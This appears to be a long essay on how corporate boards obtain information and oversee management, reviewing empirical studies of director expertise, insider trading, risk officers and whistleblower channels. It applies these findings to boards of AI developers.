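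Shai Bernstein, Xavier Giroud and Richard Townsend (2016) studied new airline routes that shortened the journey between venture capital firms and companies they had already invested in. These companies became more innovative and more likely to go public or be acquired. Venture capitalists often sit on the boards of such companies, but they have much more money at stake than ordinary independent directors, and so more reason to make the trip.

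Bang Dang Nguyen and Kasper Nielsen (2010) estimated how much investors value sitting independent directors by measuring how share prices changed when one died suddenly. Prices fell by 0.85% on average. This seems at odds with the finding that adding independent directors does little on average. The difference may be that directors who have served for years have learned the business, while new ones haven't. In support of this explanation, Faleye and colleagues found that advisory directors raised a company's value only after a year of service.

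### What directors earn on their own shares

Directors and executives may trade shares in their own company, though not on important nonpublic information, and American law makes them report these trades. Ravina and Sapienza's *What Do Independent Directors Know?* (2010) uses the reports to estimate how much independent directors know. People who regularly beat the market when they buy their company's shares probably know something that other investors don't, so the gap between executives' and independent directors' profits gives a rough measure of how much less the directors know.

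The study covers about 528,000 trades at 10,654 companies between 1986 and 2003. It focuses on purchases because people often sell shares for reasons unrelated to the company, such as spreading their risk. The table shows how far purchases outperformed the market over 180 trading days, or about nine months.

| Comparison | Executives' return above the market | How far independent directors fell short |
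|---|---|---|
| Within the same company | 12.10% | 2.12 points |
| Within the same company, allowing for size of trade and shareholding | 15.34% | 2.50 points |
| Across companies | 13.61% | 4.78 points |
| Across companies, allowing for size of trade and shareholding | 16.29% | 5.01 points |

Ravina and Sapienza describe the gap between what independent directors and executives earn on their companies' shares as relatively small. This is true within the same company, where directors earned more than four-fifths of what executives did. Across companies they earned about two-thirds, apparently because independent directors trade more often in companies whose shares do less well. The comparison within companies is the better guide to what directors know, because both groups are buying the same shares.

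Audit committee members seem to be better informed. They earned 1.89 points more than other independent directors at the same company, a difference almost as large as the average gap between directors and executives. The audit committee may hear more than the rest of the board, or boards may choose directors who already know more to serve on it.

The gap also depends on shareholder rights. At companies with the strongest shareholder rights, executives' purchases did not reliably beat the market, and directors did about as well as executives. At companies with the weakest, executives beat the market by 21%, and independent directors lagged further behind them. Executives at these companies may tell their boards less, as Ravina and Sapienza suggest. They may also just be freer to trade on what they know.

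Sales matter more for oversight because they can show whether directors knew about bad news. Neither executives nor independent directors made unusual profits on sales in general. But Ravina and Sapienza found that both groups did better than the market on sales made shortly before a sharp fall in the share price, or around the time a company corrected its published earnings.

Jensen's evidence on General Motors and other failures couldn't show whether boards were ignorant or timid. A director who sold shares before bad news came out knew something, so better information alone wouldn't have fixed every failed board. That director may still not have understood the problem or been able to stop it.

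### Friends of the executives

Some independent directors know more than others. Ying Cao, Dan Dhaliwal, Zengquan Li and Yong George Yang found in 2015 that independent directors with social ties to senior executives made more money on their sales of company shares than those without. Directors seem to learn things through these ties that they don't learn from formal reporting.

It may also make directors less willing to act on that information. Tung describes a study by Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim (2009) of Fortune 100 boards between 1996 and 2005. They checked whether formally independent directors had any of five things in common with the CEO: a university attended at about the same time, military service, a home region, an academic subject, or an industry. Directors with shared backgrounds were worse monitors, judging by CEO pay, CEO departures and company performance.

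These ties are weak compared with those in a 2003 Delaware case about the software company Oracle. Two Stanford professors on Oracle's board had to decide whether the company should pursue a lawsuit against some of its directors. One of those directors was a Stanford professor who had taught one of the two, and others had given the university large sums. The judge did not accept that the two professors were impartial. Tung notes that they could still have counted as independent under the New York Stock Exchange's rules.

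The two studies of social ties seem to fit the trade-off in Adams and Ferreira's model, where a friendlier board learns more but acts on it less. However, they used different companies and different definitions of a tie, so they don't show that the same directors learned more and acted on it less.

### What trading profits miss

Directors who know nothing useful may not trade. In the companies Ravina and Sapienza studied, about half of the independent directors traded in an average year, and 18% of those who owned shares never traded. The figures for executives were almost the same, so differences in who trades probably don't explain the small gap between the two groups' profits. But both groups' profits may overstate what a typical member knows.

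The comparison also assumes that executives trade on everything they know. Many companies restrict trading by insiders, and executives reduce their trading more than independent directors do around quarterly results. If executives avoid trading on what they know because they fear prosecution, directors will look better informed than they are.

A small gap between directors' and executives' trading profits can also mean that neither group knows much. Before late 2013, for example, Wells Fargo's independent directors could have looked as well informed as their CEO by this measure, because he hadn't yet learned the number of dismissals either.

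Directors' trading profits are an especially poor measure of what they know about technical hazards. At Boeing, six years passed between the test pilot's simulator session and the first crash. A director who knew about the problem with MCAS in 2012 had no reason to expect the share price to fall within nine months, and would have made the same profit as one who had never heard of it. A hazard that never causes an accident may never affect the share price.

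Researchers also can't use these methods to estimate how much a private AI developer's board knows, because a private company has no public record of directors' trades and few, if any, analysts publishing earnings forecasts.

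## What directors' expertise changes

Most studies of independent directors treat them as interchangeable. Masulis, Ruzzier and colleagues (2012), in *Do Independent Expert Directors Matter?*, argue that this is why researchers have found no reliable link between independence and performance. They quote the investor Warren Buffett, who sat on 19 boards over 40 years and thought most independent directors contributed very little: "These people simply did not know enough about the business." If he is right, a company could narrow the information gap between its board and management by choosing independent directors who know more about its business.

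### Understanding, noticing and being told

Expertise might help a director understand a report, notice what it leaves out, or change what the CEO is willing to share. Suppose an AI developer's board receives a report that a new model failed a dangerous task in all 50 attempts. A director who understands statistics knows that the true success rate could still be almost 6%. A director who has run such tests might also ask whether the testers gave the model the tools that customers will have, and whether anyone ran other tests that the report doesn't mention.

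The effect on the CEO is harder to predict. In Adams and Ferreira's model of friendly boards, directors who learn where to look always find the answer. Suppose instead that they find it with probability *q*, which is higher for expert directors. If they fail, the CEO is in the same position as if she had said nothing, so her net gain or loss from speaking is *q* times what it was in the original model. Expertise therefore makes that gain or loss larger but doesn't change whether she speaks.

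Directors who can work out for themselves where to look reduce *c*, the probability that only the CEO has the information. In the model, tougher boards are better when *c* is low.

Another theory paper, *Expertise, Structure, and Reputation of Corporate Boards*, finds that expertise can harm shareholders even when directors want only to maximise the company's value. The best board in its model is biased against the manager, especially when its members know a lot. Baldenius and colleagues also found that directors who lean against the CEO can be useful because they investigate more.

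Studies of real boards rarely separate these effects. They usually classify directors by their careers and then look at what their companies did.

### Directors who know the industry

Wang, Xie and Zhu (2015), in *Industry Expertise of Independent Directors and Board Monitoring*, began with two opposite predictions about directors who have worked in the company's industry. Their experience should make it easier for them to spot problems, but they may monitor executives less strictly because they share friends with them or sympathise with them, having once had the same job.

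The study covers 445 S&P 500 companies from 2000 to 2007, excluding banks and utilities. Independent directors count as industry experts if they had previously been a director or executive at another company in the same broad industry. About a quarter of the independent directors qualified.

The main test concerns accruals, the accounting entries that record income or costs before cash changes hands. Managers can use them to make profits look better, or to hold profits back for a worse year. Wang and colleagues estimated how large each company's accruals should have been given its circumstances, and treated the gap between the actual and estimated figures as a sign of manipulation. The gap averaged 5% of the company's assets.

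Companies with more industry experts on the audit committee tended to manipulate their earnings less. A quarter of companies had no experts on the committee, and at another quarter experts made up at least 40% of its independent members. Going from none to 40% was associated with a drop in unexplained accruals of 1.3% of assets, about a quarter of the average. It was also associated with a 1.6 percentage point drop in the chance that a company deliberately misreported its earnings in a given year, compared with an average chance of 8.4%.

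This could be because experts know what is normal in their industry. Wang and colleagues cite research by Ilia Dichev and others, who reported that outsiders find manipulation hard to detect, but that a large departure from what similar companies do can be a warning sign. A director has to know the industry to notice such a departure.

However, the experts made no clear difference to manipulation through business decisions, such as delaying spending to meet a profit target. Wang and colleagues suggest that audit committees worry less about this kind of manipulation because it doesn't break accounting rules. If so, experts may find problems mainly where there is already a standard to compare against.

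CEO pay tended to be lower when the compensation committee included industry experts. On a committee of four, replacing one non-expert with an industry expert corresponds to CEO pay about 6% lower than the company's circumstances would predict.

The evidence on dismissals is much weaker. Wang and colleagues conclude that boards with more industry experts are more likely to dismiss a CEO who performs badly. But the estimated link between poor profits and dismissal was almost as strong on boards with few experts (−1.88) as on boards with more (−2.08). Only one of the two estimates passed a lenient test of statistical significance, both were close to the threshold, and the sample contained only 70 forced departures.

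### Where expertise seems to matter most

Masulis and colleagues used the same definition of an expert to study a wider group, the S&P 1500, from 2000 to 2008. Companies with a larger share of industry experts had a higher market value relative to their accounting value. Independent directors without industry experience made no measurable difference.

The benefit appeared only at companies that spent money on research, and only at those followed by few analysts or by analysts who disagreed. These are the hard-to-understand companies where Duchin and colleagues found that adding outsiders hurt performance. The two results are compatible if the damage came from outsiders who didn't know the industry. Wang and colleagues also found that experts reduced manipulation more at companies with greater information asymmetry, but the two estimates are so imprecise that the difference between them could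 easily be due to chance.

Masulis and colleagues also found fewer industry experts on the boards of powerful CEOs. They think such CEOs discourage the appointments because experts are harder to control. That would be indirect evidence that CEOs expect expert directors to constrain them, though experts may also avoid boards that a CEO dominates.

If experts mostly join companies whose CEOs are weak, those companies may be better run simply because their CEOs are weak, which complicates the comparison with companies that have no experts on their boards.

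American antitrust law stops competitors from sharing directors, so some companies that want industry knowledge appoint people from their suppliers' or customers' industries instead. Dass, Kini and colleagues (2014), in *Do Directors from Related Industries Help Bridge the Information Gap?*, found that companies with such directors were worth more and earned a higher return on their assets, and that the gains were larger where information problems were worse. Share prices also rose when companies announced the appointments.

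Directors from related industries may know things that the CEO doesn't. A director from the steel industry, for example, can tell a carmaker's executives that steel prices are about to rise. *Directors' Informational Role in Corporate Voluntary Disclosure* supports this account. It links such directors to more accurate profit forecasts by management, even where they were unlikely to be monitoring management.

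Dass and colleagues argue that the same knowledge helps the board check what managers tell it about those industries. It would help the board less in finding a problem inside the company's own laboratories.

Companies where the CEO also chaired the board were more likely to have directors from related industries. Masulis and colleagues found the opposite for industry experts, who were less common on the boards of powerful CEOs. Perhaps CEOs welcome outsiders who bring news about suppliers but are warier of those who have done a job like their own. No study cited here tests that directly.

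The appointments also have drawbacks. A director who works for a supplier has a conflict of interest and might leak plans to competitors, and the seat could have gone to someone else. Directors may also show favouritism. CFO, a trade publication, reports on research in which directors of highly diversified companies influenced those companies to invest too much in the industries the directors knew best.

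### Bankers on the board

Simple correlations involving directors' financial expertise can easily mislead. *Financial Expertise of Directors* (Güner, Malmendier and Tate, 2007; later published in the *Journal of Financial Economics*) followed 282 large American non-financial companies from 1988 to 2001.

When a company can't borrow easily, its investment rises and falls with the cash it earns. At a typical company in the study, an extra dollar of cash went with 36 cents of extra investment, compared with 24 cents when a commercial banker sat on the board. The obvious explanation is that bankers understand lending and help companies pay for good projects they couldn't otherwise afford.

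Companies with steady investment may simply attract bankers to their boards, so Güner and colleagues compared each company with itself over time. They could do this because 104 of the 282 companies gained or lost their bankers during the study. The effect shrank but did not disappear.

They then looked for a reason, unrelated to the need for money, why some companies had fewer bankers on their boards. American banks were in crisis in the late 1970s and early 1980s, so fewer bankers were available to serve as directors. A company that happened to fill many seats between 1976 and 1985 therefore tended to have fewer bankers on its board years later. Using only this difference, they found the same pattern, although the estimate was less precise. As expected, they found no such pattern when they applied the same method to directors appointed between 1966 and 1975, before the crisis.

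Bankers on boards probably changed how companies invested, but the effect appeared only at companies that could already borrow easily. The companies that most needed help got none, so the obvious explanation, that bankers helped companies that struggled to borrow, was wrong.

The loans follow a similar pattern. Among companies that could borrow easily, those with a director from a lending bank took loans about $911 million larger than those of comparable companies with no banker on the board. Among companies short of money, the difference was $213 million. The companies that could borrow easily also had poorer investment opportunities than others in their industries, and their return on assets, relative to those industries, fell by 1.7 percentage points from the year before the loan to the year after. Güner and colleagues conclude that the bankers were probably serving their banks' interests.

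The result for loan size is weaker than the one for investment, because it was no longer statistically significant when each company was compared with itself. The evidence on investment bankers is weaker still. Share prices fell by 1.33% around takeover bids by companies with an investment banker on the board, compared with 0.32% for other companies. The study had no event like the banking crisis that could show whether the bankers caused the worse deals.

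Other financial experts, such as accountants, finance executives and finance professors, had almost no measurable effect on any of these decisions. Bankers had little effect on matters such as CEO pay, where their employers had nothing to gain. These directors therefore seem to have changed decisions when they had both the knowledge and a reason of their own to use it.

That matters for rules that call for expertise but don't address directors' interests. Sarbanes-Oxley requires listed companies to say whether their audit committee includes a financial expert. An early definition would have covered only people with direct accounting experience. After businesses complained that there were too few such people, regulators widened it so that bankers could also qualify.

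### Experts who took more risk

The 2008 financial crisis seemed to show that banks needed more expert directors. Citigroup reportedly had no independent director with extensive banking experience before its huge mortgage losses, and it later announced plans to add some. In 2009, after pressure from regulators, Bank of America replaced two outside directors with four who had backgrounds in banking or financial oversight.

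Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the financial crisis, by both balance-sheet and market measures. These banks did slightly better than others before the crisis and much worse during it. In a 2010 draft by Minton and colleagues, the link between expertise and losses was stronger at larger banks.

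Minton and colleagues think the expert directors supported risks that looked good for shareholders at the time. They report that the results are not explained by powerful CEOs picking compliant experts to approve their plans.

A simplified example shows why a competent and loyal director might do that. Suppose a bank has $100 of assets and owes $95 to depositors and other lenders, which leaves $5 for shareholders. A trade is equally likely to raise the assets to $110 or cut them to $90, so on average it gains nothing. If it succeeds, shareholders have $15. If it fails, they have nothing, and the lenders or the government lose the other $5 because shareholders can't lose more than they put in. Shareholders end up with $7.50 on average rather than $5, so the trade is good for them and bad for the lenders or the government.

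A director who doesn't understand the trade may vote against it out of caution, while an expert who thinks her job is to serve shareholders should vote for it. In this case, closing the information gap between the board and management makes the outcome worse for people outside the company.

Fernandes and Fich (2009), by contrast, studied 398 American banks in 2006 and 2007 and found that those whose outside directors had more financial experience had better share returns in the crisis, were less likely to fail and received less bailout money. These banks' shares also did better when Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers collapsed.

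The two studies cover the same crisis in the same country, so at least one of them is a poor guide to how expertise affects a bank. They used different samples and may have counted different people as experts. In both, banks chose their own directors, and a bank planning to expand into complicated securities had good reason to hire people who understood them. That would produce Minton's result even if the experts had no influence. Fernandes and Fich's result could similarly arise if cautious banks tended to hire experienced directors.

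I would not rely on either study to predict whether a new expert will make a bank safer. But the mechanism behind Minton's result is convincing on its own, because it requires only that directors understand a risk and that the company doesn't bear all the losses from it.

### Technology, cybersecurity and AI

Most figures on directors' technical expertise come from counting what companies write in director biographies. EY, an accounting firm, reviewed the 2025 filings of Fortune 100 companies and found that 44% mentioned AI when describing their directors' qualifications, up from 26% a year earlier. This shows that companies want investors to see AI experience on their boards, but the count doesn't separate directors who have trained models from those who chaired a company while it bought AI software.

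MIT's Center for Information Systems Research linked such backgrounds to financial results in 2025, reporting that companies whose boards it rated as "digitally and AI savvy" earned a return on equity about 11 percentage points above their peers, while other companies fell below their industry average. A few part-time directors could not plausibly produce a gap that large. Profitable companies that already use technology well are probably more likely to want directors who understand it, and probably find them easier to recruit.

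Security breaches would be a better test, because they are closer to what a technical expert is supposed to prevent. In 2016 Julia Higgs, Robert Pinsker, Thomas Smith and George Young found that companies with a technology committee on the board were more likely to report a breach in a given year than companies without one.

The link does not show that the committees caused breaches. It came mainly from recently formed committees and weakened as they became established. Companies at high risk may have set up committees because they expected attacks. A committee may also make a company better at finding and disclosing breaches. If two companies each suffer ten intrusions a year, and one finds and reports six while the other reports three, the more careful company will appear to have been breached twice as often.

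The same problem applies to any hazard that someone has to look for. An AI developer whose directors insist on more model evaluations will find dangerous behaviour more often, at least at first.

In 2022 the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission proposed requiring listed companies to disclose which directors had cybersecurity expertise. It dropped this requirement from the final rule in 2023, partly because it accepted that management does most of the work on cybersecurity and that directors with general experience of risk can often oversee it. This argument is reasonable for a retailer, whose directors can hire an outside firm to test its systems against known standards. It is weaker where the standards are still being written, because directors then have to judge whether the test itself was any good.

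Masulis and colleagues found that companies with more industry experts on the board obtained more patents, and that other inventors cited those patents more often. This is the closest thing to a measured benefit of board expertise for technical work, but patents measure successful invention, and a very inventive company can still be unsafe.

### How much the designs can prove

In *Board Structure, Director Expertise, and Advisory Role of Outside Directors*, Kang describes the evidence on expertise as mixed, largely because companies choose their boards. The studies deal with this selection problem in very different ways.

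| Study | Experts | How it handles selection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Güner and colleagues, on investment | Commercial bankers | Same company over time; shortage of bankers in an earlier crisis; placebo test | Estimate is imprecise |
| Güner and colleagues, on takeovers | Investment bankers | Controls for other differences | Companies planning deals may recruit bankers |
| Wang and colleagues, on accounts | Industry experts on audit committees | Same company over time; number of similar companies nearby | Nearby companies barely predict who joins |
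| Masulis and colleagues | Industry experts | Number of similar companies nearby | Relies on much the same prediction |
| Minton and colleagues | Financial experts at banks | Checks whether powerful CEOs drive the result | Banks that want risk may want experts |
| MIT's research centre | Directors with digital or AI experience | Comparison with industry peers | Successful companies may attract them |

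Wang and colleagues used the number of nearby companies in the same broad industry, leaving out direct competitors, to predict how many experts each company's audit committee would have. Directors often join boards close to home, so a company with more of these neighbours should find it easier to recruit experts.

The prediction is poor, with a test statistic of about 3.4, while a common rule of thumb is to trust such a method only if the statistic is at least 10. The resulting estimate is also too big. It implies that moving from no experts to 40% would reduce unexplained accruals by 6.3% of assets, but the average company had only 5%. The earlier comparison of each company with itself, which gave 1.3%, is more believable.

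That comparison can still be wrong if something else changed at the same time. For example, after an embarrassing problem with its accounts, a company might appoint an industry expert to its board and hire a stricter finance chief in the same year. Researchers would then credit the expert with improvements that the finance chief made.

The effects of independence have been easier to study, because new rules forced some companies to change their boards. *Board Structure and Acquirer Performance* (Dahya, Golubov and colleagues, 2013) uses British reforms. After a 1992 report asked listed companies to have at least three outside directors, the share of outsiders on British boards rose from 31% to 41% in three years. Investors responded better to takeovers by companies that complied, but only when the target was a listed company, about which outside directors could find plenty of public information.

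Researchers could run the same kind of test if rules required some companies, but not similar ones, to appoint industry or technical experts. Without such a test, they can say with some confidence that boards with expert directors differ from other boards, but with much less confidence that the experts cause the differences.

### Recent experience on the right committee

The best evidence that expertise helps oversight comes from audit committees. Wang and colleagues tried to find out which kind of experience was responsible. Experience from the previous ten years was associated with less accounting manipulation, while older experience had no clear effect. Experience as an executive had a clearer effect than experience only as an outside director, perhaps because outside directors had relied on what managers told them. Experience in finance or accounting jobs within the industry had about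 twice the effect of other industry experience.

These comparisons are less certain than they sound. The estimate for older experience is so imprecise that the true value could be as large as the one for recent experience, and the estimates for executives and outside directors are fairly close.

After allowing for industry experience, Wang and colleagues found that the share of audit committee members with an accounting qualification or a background as a finance executive made no measurable difference to the manipulation of accounts. Most large companies may already have had enough accounting knowledge on the committee, so one more accountant added little. Another possible explanation is that an accountant can understand a report from any industry, but someone who has produced such figures in the same industry is more likely to notice what is wrong with it, because they know which figures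 managers can manipulate.

Where the experts sat also mattered. Industry experts on the audit committee were associated with cleaner accounts, but experts on the board as a whole had no statistically significant effect. Audit committees see the accounts in detail and question the auditors. In a sample of S&P 500 companies from the same years, they met almost nine times a year. An expert elsewhere on the board may know what to ask but never see the document that would prompt the question.

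For a board overseeing a technical hazard, the nearest equivalent is a director who has recently done such testing and sits on the committee that receives the results. Such people are hard to appoint as independent directors. In an industry with only a few companies, most of them either work for a competitor or have recently left the company. Antitrust law may bar those who work for a competitor, and the New York Stock Exchange doesn't treat former employees as independent until three years after they leave. In a fast-moving field, much of what they know may be out of date by then.

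## Sources of information that do not run through the CEO

A director who has run safety tests herself still needs to see the company's results, which usually reach the board through the CEO. Directors can also hear from other people, such as a second executive on the board, a risk officer, an outside adviser or an anonymous employee.

### What a second channel adds

In the earlier example, four people each passed on 80% of the warnings they received, so 41% reached the board. Suppose the AI developer adds a safety officer who reports directly to the directors, and she passes on half of all warnings. The board now misses a warning only when both channels fail. If they fail independently, that happens about 30% of the time (0.59 × 0.5), so the board hears about 70% of warnings.

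Two channels inside one company are rarely that independent. Every warning in the example starts with a tester who reports 80% of what she sees. If the safety officer depends on the same tester, neither channel carries the warnings the tester doesn't report, and the board hears about 65%. The gain shrinks further if both channels drop warnings for the same reason, for example, because everyone passes on only the most alarming ones. The safety officer then reports everything the CEO reports and a little more, so the board hears 50%. If the safety officer passed on 41% or less of all warnings, she would add nothing.

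With two channels, the board can also estimate how many warnings it is missing, by a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose directors hear 20 warnings in a year through the CEO and 25 through the safety officer, and 10 of these come through both. The officer reported half of the CEO's 20, so her 25 are probably about half of all warnings. That implies a total of about 50, of which the board has heard 35. The method assumes the channels are independent. If both favour alarming warnings, they will overlap more and the estimate will be too low.

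*The information value of corporate social responsibility* (John, Lee and Oh, 2018) adds a second source of information to Adams and Ferreira's model of friendly boards. If the CEO won't tell directors which subject is important, they can pay to consult stakeholders, such as employees or local communities, who may know.

Consulting stakeholders could change the kind of board shareholders want. In the earlier example with easier monitoring, shareholders preferred a friendly board if the chance that only the CEO had the information was above roughly 11%. If that chance is 20%, their expected loss is 0.011 with a friendly board and 0.018 with a fully independent one. If stakeholders also have the information half the time, the chance falls to 10% and the independent board's loss drops to just under 0.010, before the cost of consulting them. Shareholders can then choose the independent board.

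In this model, having stakeholders as a second source doesn't make the CEO more willing to talk. Her choice matters only when stakeholders don't know the answer, so she decides as she would without them. A real CEO who feared punishment for hiding something would have more reason to speak, because stakeholders would make the board more likely to find out.

The CEO might also try to disable the second source, stakeholder consultation. In an extension of the model, she proposes a rival social programme that gives the board no information, and she competes with the directors for control of the agenda. Consulting stakeholders is then less useful, but it still helps as long as the board sometimes wins that contest.

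John and colleagues tested the theory on American companies from 1999 to 2013. Companies whose boards were more independent had higher social responsibility ratings, and the link was stronger at companies that were hard for outsiders to understand. That fits the theory, but a rating of a company's social programmes is a very indirect measure of what its directors hear.

### Other executives on the board

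Raheja's model suggests that executives will tell the board about a bad project if they are competing for the CEO's job. Boumosleh and Reeb (2009), in *Inside directors, managerial competition, and the asymmetric information problem*, found more inside directors at companies with greater information asymmetry. Where insiders made up a larger share of the board, CEOs earned less and had less influence, and companies relied more on accounting results to measure performance. Boumosleh and Reeb conclude that insiders weaken the CEO's position as gatekeeper.

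These benefits shrank as the number of insiders grew. A third insider probably knows much of what the first two know. Causation could also run the other way, since a weak CEO may be unable to keep rivals off the board and probably also earns less.

An executive who depends on the CEO for her next promotion is a poor source of information for the board. *Are All Inside Directors the Same?* (Masulis and Mobbs, 2008) treats a seat on another company's board as a sign that an executive depends less on the CEO, because the directors there have seen her work and might hire her. At the end of 2003, almost half of companies had at least one executive besides the CEO on the board, but only about a tenth of those executives had an outside seat.

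Having one of these executives on the board instead of an ordinary insider was associated with annual operating performance 1.38 percentage points higher, relative to the industry, and a market-to-book ratio 5.8% higher. The differences were larger (2.25 points and 7.7%) at companies where technical knowledge mattered most, judging by research spending, capital spending and whether the industry was high-tech. Share prices also rose when an inside director joined the board of an unconnected company, and fell when a director with such a seat left. Investors didn't react clearly when ordinary insiders left.

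Masulis and Mobbs also found that these executives' companies were performing better before the executives got their outside seats. This suggests that other companies invite talented managers, who would improve results whether or not they told the board anything. Share prices may have risen just because investors learned that another company thinks highly of the executive. A later version of *Are all inside directors the same?* comes closer to measuring oversight, reporting that companies with such insiders made better acquisitions and overstated their earnings less often.

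### Chief risk officers

A more formal channel is the chief risk officer (CRO), an executive responsible for risk across the whole company. Most of the evidence on CROs comes from banks. Ellul and Yerramilli's *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2012), later published in the *Journal of Finance*, scored the risk management of 72 listed American banks for each year from 1994 to 2009.

Four of the six items in the score concern the CRO: whether the bank had one, whether the CRO was an executive officer, whether the CRO was among the five best-paid executives, and how the CRO's pay compared with the CEO's. The other two concern the board's risk committee: whether any independent member had worked in banking or finance, and whether the committee met more often than average. Ellul and Yerramilli set the weights by principal component analysis, so they didn't have to judge which items mattered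 most.

Tail risk here means the average fall in a bank's shares on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, and it was typically 4.7%. When a bank's score was one standard deviation higher than usual for that bank, its tail risk the next year was about 13% lower, which would reduce 4.7% to about 4.1%. Comparing different banks gives a smaller reduction of about 5%. Banks with higher scores before the 2008 crisis also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns during it.

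None of the six items records whom the CRO reported to, so the score measures the CRO's status and the committee's activity but not whether the board had a second channel of information. When Ellul and Yerramilli separated the two parts, lower tail risk and fewer bad loans during the crisis were associated mainly with the committee's experience and activity, and higher profits mainly with the CRO's relative pay. When they compared each bank with itself over the longer period, neither part alone was clearly linked to tail risk.

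Cautious banks may choose both powerful risk officers and safer investments, so the officers may not be what reduces risk. Some of Ellul and Yerramilli's own results support this explanation, because they suggest that a bank's attitude to risk lasts. Banks with high tail risk during the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management in the following years, and did not strengthen it more than other banks did.

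To address this objection, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each bank's score from how much other banks of similar size had raised theirs between 1998 and 2000, and the link with tail risk remained. By the usual rule of thumb, which sets a threshold of 10 for the test statistic, the prediction was strong enough for the crisis years (12.8) but slightly too weak for the longer period (9.2). But banks of similar size may also have similar supervisors and lines of business, which could affect their risk directly. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude that changes in banks' caution can't explain the whole link, though they think the two explanations are very difficult to separate.

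*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) did record the reporting line. Its data cover 372 American banks in 2006, but only 85, mostly larger ones, had published enough detail about their reporting lines. The table compares each group with the other banks in the sample, after allowing for size, capital, board composition and other differences.

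| CRO reported to | Banks | Share return, July 2007 to December 2008 | Return on equity, 2007 and 2008 combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board | 7 | 24 points higher | 9.5 points higher |
| The CEO | 6 | 28 points lower | 16.6 points lower |

Share returns in the two groups differ by about 52 percentage points, twice the 26% loss of the average bank in this sample. A reporting line alone could hardly have caused that. The estimates also depend on only 13 banks, so one unusual bank could change them considerably.

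Aebi and colleagues recorded the reporting lines before the crisis, so the losses can't have caused them. The findings also held after they controlled for each bank's performance in the 1998 crisis. But they had no equivalent of Ellul and Yerramilli's prediction from similar banks, and they accept that an unmeasured factor may explain both the reporting line and the bank's performance. For example, a bank whose directors care about risk might ask the CRO to report to them and also make safer loans.

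Having the CRO among the top executives made no clear difference to share returns. Banks with a risk committee had lower returns than those without one unless the committee met often. The estimates imply that the committee had to meet more than about six times a year for the bank to do better, and the average committee met four times.

Neither study measured what directors knew. If a CRO who reports to the board does make a bank safer, it may be because directors hear more, or because traders are less willing to ignore someone with the board's support.

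### Staff, advisers and whistleblowers

Directors can also speak to staff directly. John and colleagues describe how Jill Ker Conway, an independent director at Nike, set up a corporate responsibility committee in 2001. Four of its five members were independent directors. The committee started studies of contract factories and, after an 18-month project involving employees, identified the causes of excessive overtime. Nike executives said that the board's discussions of labour in the supply chain made progress only once the committee existed. This is one success story, but the committee was looking for a specific kind of problem and had found people who knew about it.

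Boards can also learn from advisers they hire themselves, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave audit committees of listed American companies the power to do this at the company's expense. Wells Fargo's independent directors hired lawyers, but only after the scandal was public.

An adviser who works for the board isn't necessarily tougher on management. Kevin Murphy and Tatiana Sandino found in 2010 that American CEOs earned more at companies where the pay consultant worked for the board instead of management. Boards that expect criticism of high pay may be more likely to hire their own consultant, so the consultants may not have caused the higher pay.

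Sarbanes-Oxley also requires audit committees to have a way for employees to complain confidentially and anonymously about accounting. That requirement wouldn't have covered listeria in an ice-cream plant or a test pilot's experience in a simulator. A 2020 study by Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch of records from American companies' internal reporting systems found that companies whose employees filed more reports later faced fewer serious lawsuits and smaller government fines. As with security breaches, a higher count may therefore be a good sign, because employees who trust the system use it. Another possible explanation is that well-run companies encourage both reporting and good conduct.

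A hotline gives the board a second source of information only if managers don't decide which complaints the board sees. At Boeing, a body reviewed safety complaints, but managers allegedly decided which ones reached the board.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI developers have an internal audit function that is protected from peer pressure and can challenge decisions.

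### Outsiders who produce information

Journalists, regulators, analysts and outside auditors also produce information that the CEO doesn't write. In a 2010 paper, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied fraud cases at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and found that employees, journalists and industry regulators each exposed more frauds than the Securities and Exchange Commission or the companies' auditors did. The sample includes only exposed frauds, and public exposure often comes too late for the board to prevent the harm.

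Even so, it can make a board pay attention, as a newspaper article and a lawsuit did at Wells Fargo.

Analysts are more useful for financial problems, because directors can compare their forecasts with management's. But analysts get much of their information from management too, and few have reason to study a safety hazard that isn't affecting earnings.

Regulators can inspect a company and demand documents, but they may still depend on it for technical facts. The Federal Aviation Administration relied partly on Boeing employees to check the 737 MAX on its behalf. The House transportation committee concluded that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the agency, including how long a test pilot took to respond to MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software. A Boeing director who relied on the agency's approval would therefore have been relying partly on Boeing's own information.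 Outside evaluations of an AI model can have the same problem if the developer decides what the evaluators may test.

### What it can cost to go around the CEO

Executives may tell a board less if they think it is checking up on them, and the second channel has to make up for that loss. If it carries half of all warnings, the board hears more than the 41% it heard before, even if the CEO stops passing on any. If it carries only a quarter, the board is worse off once the share arriving through the CEO falls below about 21%. These figures cover only warnings. The CEO also tells directors about strategy, customers and staff, which no hotline can replace.

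There is little direct evidence on how much executives hold back from directors. Armstrong found weak evidence of resistance by well-protected managers, but it concerns what they told investors, not directors.

A second channel also takes up directors' time. Managers who filter warnings discard false alarms as well as real warnings, so a board that receives every complaint has to sort them itself. A committee that meets four times a year would probably need someone to do this, ideally a person who doesn't work for the managers the complaints are about.

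Boards may also find it hard to defend a strong risk officer in good years. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with stronger risk management had better share returns in 2007 and 2008 but not in other years. Aebi and colleagues warn that giving the CRO equal standing with the CEO may reduce a bank's performance outside a crisis. A CRO who argues against a profitable trade for five years will look wrong for most of that time, and the board may let management weaken the role just before the bank needs it.

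Managers can also capture the channels that report on them. Ellul and Yerramilli raise the possibility that banks appoint risk officers without real power just to satisfy supervisors. Every bank in their sample had a chief risk officer by 2008, up from 40% in 1994, so the title alone is little evidence of power. Benjamin Keys and colleagues found in 2009 that lenders whose risk managers received a larger share of top executives' pay had fewer defaults on their mortgages. This suggests that risk managers' status matters, although lenders that are already cautious may simply pay them more.

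Outside auditors can lose their independence too. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting, which gave Andersen a strong reason to keep Enron's managers happy.

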